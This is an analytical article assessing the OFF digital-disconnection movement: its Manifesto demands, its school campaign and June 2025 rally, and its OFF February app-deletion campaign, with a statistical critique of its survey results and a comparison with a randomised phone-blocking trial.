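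A ban on micro-targeted advertising would affect AI less directly. Learning algorithms predict who will respond to which advertisement, and a ban would remove much of the reason to collect the data behind those predictions. Companies could still advertise running shoes next to an article about marathons. European Union law already bars online platforms from targeting minors with advertising based on profiling, so a ban would mainly affect adults. Small businesses with unusual products would probably lose the most, because they can't afford to advertise to everyone.

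The signatories also want people to be able to use services, especially public ones, without digital tools. They want devices and apps to have a real "off" function, so that users switch them on and off deliberately. Neither demand is mainly about AI, although a right to deal with a person matters more if offices replace their staff with chatbots. An off button on a phone gives its owner some control over the phone, but it wouldn't help anyone shut down a dangerous AI system in a data centre run by someone else.

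Oddly, the weapons ban is the only demand that deals specifically with machines escaping human control, the gravest danger the Manifesto describes. The signatories propose a "technological de-escalation", but only where technology has a "proven negative collective impact", and nobody can prove extinction in advance. They also refuse to accept machines that people can't recognise as machines, but their demands include no rule on labelling.

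They do anticipate the objection about competitiveness that Dans raised with Hidalgo in 2022. They concede that economic and strategic power depends heavily on technology, which discourages limits on it, but reply that an "existential challenge" demands more than soft recommendations. That reply depends on the challenge being existential, which is the claim they argue for least.

In an undated blog post, the writer Tim Boucher largely approves of the Manifesto. He likes its attention to the whole technological system, since he considers AI only a small, visible part of it. He says he would change or emphasise some things differently, but doesn't name them. He contrasts the Manifesto with one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considers enemies. Andreessen, who was not responding to OFF,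 argues that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. OFF's signatories need to answer this argument, because they acknowledge technology's advantages only in general terms and never estimate the losses their own measures would cause.

### Schools and the protest of June 2025

The OFF Movement's school campaign, OFF EdTech, is mostly active in Spain. The movement describes it as a list of 12 problems with educational technology and five proposals.

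The OFF Movement's strongest evidence concerns privacy. Its campaign material states that 89% of the educational platforms recommended during the pandemic involved some surveillance or exploitation of children's data, and that 39 of 42 governments favoured uses that violated children's rights. The figures match those in UNESCO's 2023 report on technology in education, but UNESCO wrote more cautiously that the products could monitor children and that the governments had encouraged uses that risked or infringed children's rights.

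These findings support strict limits on data collection more than a return to paper, since a school could use software that collects no data. In its case against screens themselves, the campaign cites Sweden, where the authorities decided in 2023 to go back to textbooks after advice from experts coordinated by the Karolinska Institute. Sweden's decision is a reason to take concerns about screens seriously, but it doesn't show that pupils learned more afterwards.

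On Saturday 7 June 2025 the movement held what it calls its first major national rally, with simultaneous events in 12 Spanish cities. Five of the events were information tables, including those in Vigo, Huesca and Menorca, so the protest was smaller than that description suggests. Medical organizations supported it, including the Spanish Association of Pediatrics and the Spanish Society of Adolescent Medicine.

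The rally's organisers demanded a ban on social media for minors, a minimum legal age for smartphones, less digital technology in schools, training for families and teachers, and limits on screen time in line with medical advice. None of these demands mentions AI. The organisers also gave the "right to disconnection" a new meaning. In the Manifesto, the phrase means that people have the added choice of doing without digital tools. At the rally, it included forbidding children to use some of them, which restricts their choice, though there may be good reasons for doing so.

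### OFF February 2026

The movement's largest campaign asks people to delete social media apps from their phones throughout February. Hidalgo modelled it on Dry January, the British campaign to give up alcohol for a month, because even people who don't take part in it hear the debate about drinking. Participants keep their accounts and can still use social media in a browser. They can also leave WhatsApp on their phones, because many people can't easily do without it.

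These rules are sensible if the problem is compulsive checking. Opening a browser and logging in takes a little effort, which gives people a moment to decide whether they want to use the site. The rules also allow someone to complete OFF February while using Instagram every day.

Most of the published results come from the *OFF February Barometer*, a questionnaire the OFF Foundation sent to people who had registered on the campaign's website. They answered one half when they received it and the other from 1 March, using the same device and browser, with instructions to keep the tab open throughout. Anyone who closed the tab or changed phones could easily drop out of the survey. People who gave up the challenge in the first week also had less reason to come back and report it.

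The OFF Movement's *Turn Off Distractions Reclaim Your Time* reports that 85% of participants reached the end without reinstalling an app and 34% had reinstalled none afterwards, though it still labels these results preliminary. If both figures describe the same group, about three-fifths of those who finished soon reinstalled at least one app, though some may use it less than before. The movement does not say how many people answered.

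Participants reported saving an average of 1 hour 48 minutes a day, or about 50 hours over 28 days. The campaign had promised 54 hours, which Hidalgo told Cambridge is the average time people in the United Kingdom spend on social media in a month. An average user would have to stop completely to save that much, so the reported saving is surprisingly high given that browsers were allowed. People who sign up may be heavier users than average, with more time to save, and the advertised figure may also have influenced their answers. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, a 2024 study, calls people's own reports of their phone time "notoriously unreliable".

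The OFF Movement also reports that 95% thought taking part had improved their mental health, their concentration or their dealings with other people. The figure includes anyone who noticed just one of these improvements, and participants had just spent a month on a challenge designed to produce them.

### The estimate of 1.3 million participants

In a separate survey, the polling company Metroscopia interviewed 1,390 people in Spain and France in March and April 2026. Based on this survey, the movement estimates that 1.3 million people in the two countries took part in the campaign and that 9.7 million adults had heard of it.

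Spain and France have roughly 95 million adults in total, so 1.3 million is about 1.4%, or about 19 people in a sample of 1,390. Even with a perfectly random sample, sampling error means the true number could be from about 0.8 to 2 million. The estimate of awareness is more reliable because it is based on about 140 people.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem than chance. If one person in a hundred said yes by mistake, perhaps because they had cut down on social media that month for some other reason, that would account for 14 of the 19 yes answers. The figure also implies that about one in eight of those who had heard of the campaign joined it, which is a lot for a first edition. The sociologist José Juan Toharia, who has served as Metroscopia's president, signed the Manifesto. A poll by an unconnected company would be more persuasive, though his signature is no reason to think Metroscopia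 altered anything. The number of registrations would give a firmer minimum, though registration was optional.

### Comparison with a randomised trial

In a much stricter test, Castelo and colleagues randomly assigned 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for either the first two weeks of the study or the next two. The second group served as a comparison during the first two weeks. Everyone could still call, text and use the internet on a computer, and an app recorded whether the block was on.

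| | OFF February | Castelo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Volunteers who registered online | iPhone users in the US and Canada, with payment |
| What they gave up | Social media apps on the phone | All internet on the phone |
| Length | 28 days | 14 days |
| Comparison group | None | People who started two weeks later |
| Measure of time | Participants' own reports | Screenshots of the phone's screen-time page |
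| Kept to it | 85% | 25.5% |
| Daily time saved | 1 hour 48 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes (first group) |

The two completion rates are not directly comparable, because giving up maps and email is harder than giving up Instagram. The trial's rate also includes everyone who agreed to take part, even the 201 people who never set up the block. If OFF counted everyone who registered, its 85% would probably fall a good deal. Only 119 people in the trial kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, so *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at one of the researchers' universities, is slightly wrong to say that a quarter went "the full two weeks offline".

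In the trial, well-being, mental health and attention all improved in the group with the block and stayed about the same in the group that was waiting. When the second group started its own block, it improved too. The average changes were moderate for well-being (0.45) and mental health (0.56) and small for attention (0.23), in standard deviations of the change between people. The attention result is the smallest but the most convincing, because the researchers measured attention with a task, and people can't improve their score just by believing that they feel better. Participants pressed a key when they saw a city and held back when they saw a mountain.

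Some of the headline comparisons are too generous. Castelo and colleagues write that the effect on depression symptoms was larger than that of antidepressants. They warn that the people and treatments differ. Drug trials also usually subtract the improvement that patients show on a placebo, and this trial had no placebo. Castelo and colleagues report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three measures. However, about half of the waiting group improved on each measure without any block. If those improvements were independent of one another, about 86% of that group would have improved on at least one.

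The sample was also favourable, since 83% of participants were motivated to use their phones less, and those who finished the trial had started with better mental health than those who dropped out. OFF February's volunteers are probably similarly motivated, so the trial is a reasonable guide to whether such people can benefit, but it is less useful for estimating how much they gain from deleting social media alone. Castelo and colleagues note that blocking Facebook had only a fifth of the effect they found, and they leave open what effect blocking all social media would have.

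Two weeks after the block ended, the first group was still using its phones 49 minutes a day less than at the start. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an earlier German trial in which people either gave up their smartphones for a week or used them an hour less each day. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. This supports OFF February's lenient rules and suggests that the movement should ask how much people use their apps after reinstalling them, not just whether they reinstall them. It could also ask half of its registered volunteers to wait until March, to create a comparison group at almost no cost.
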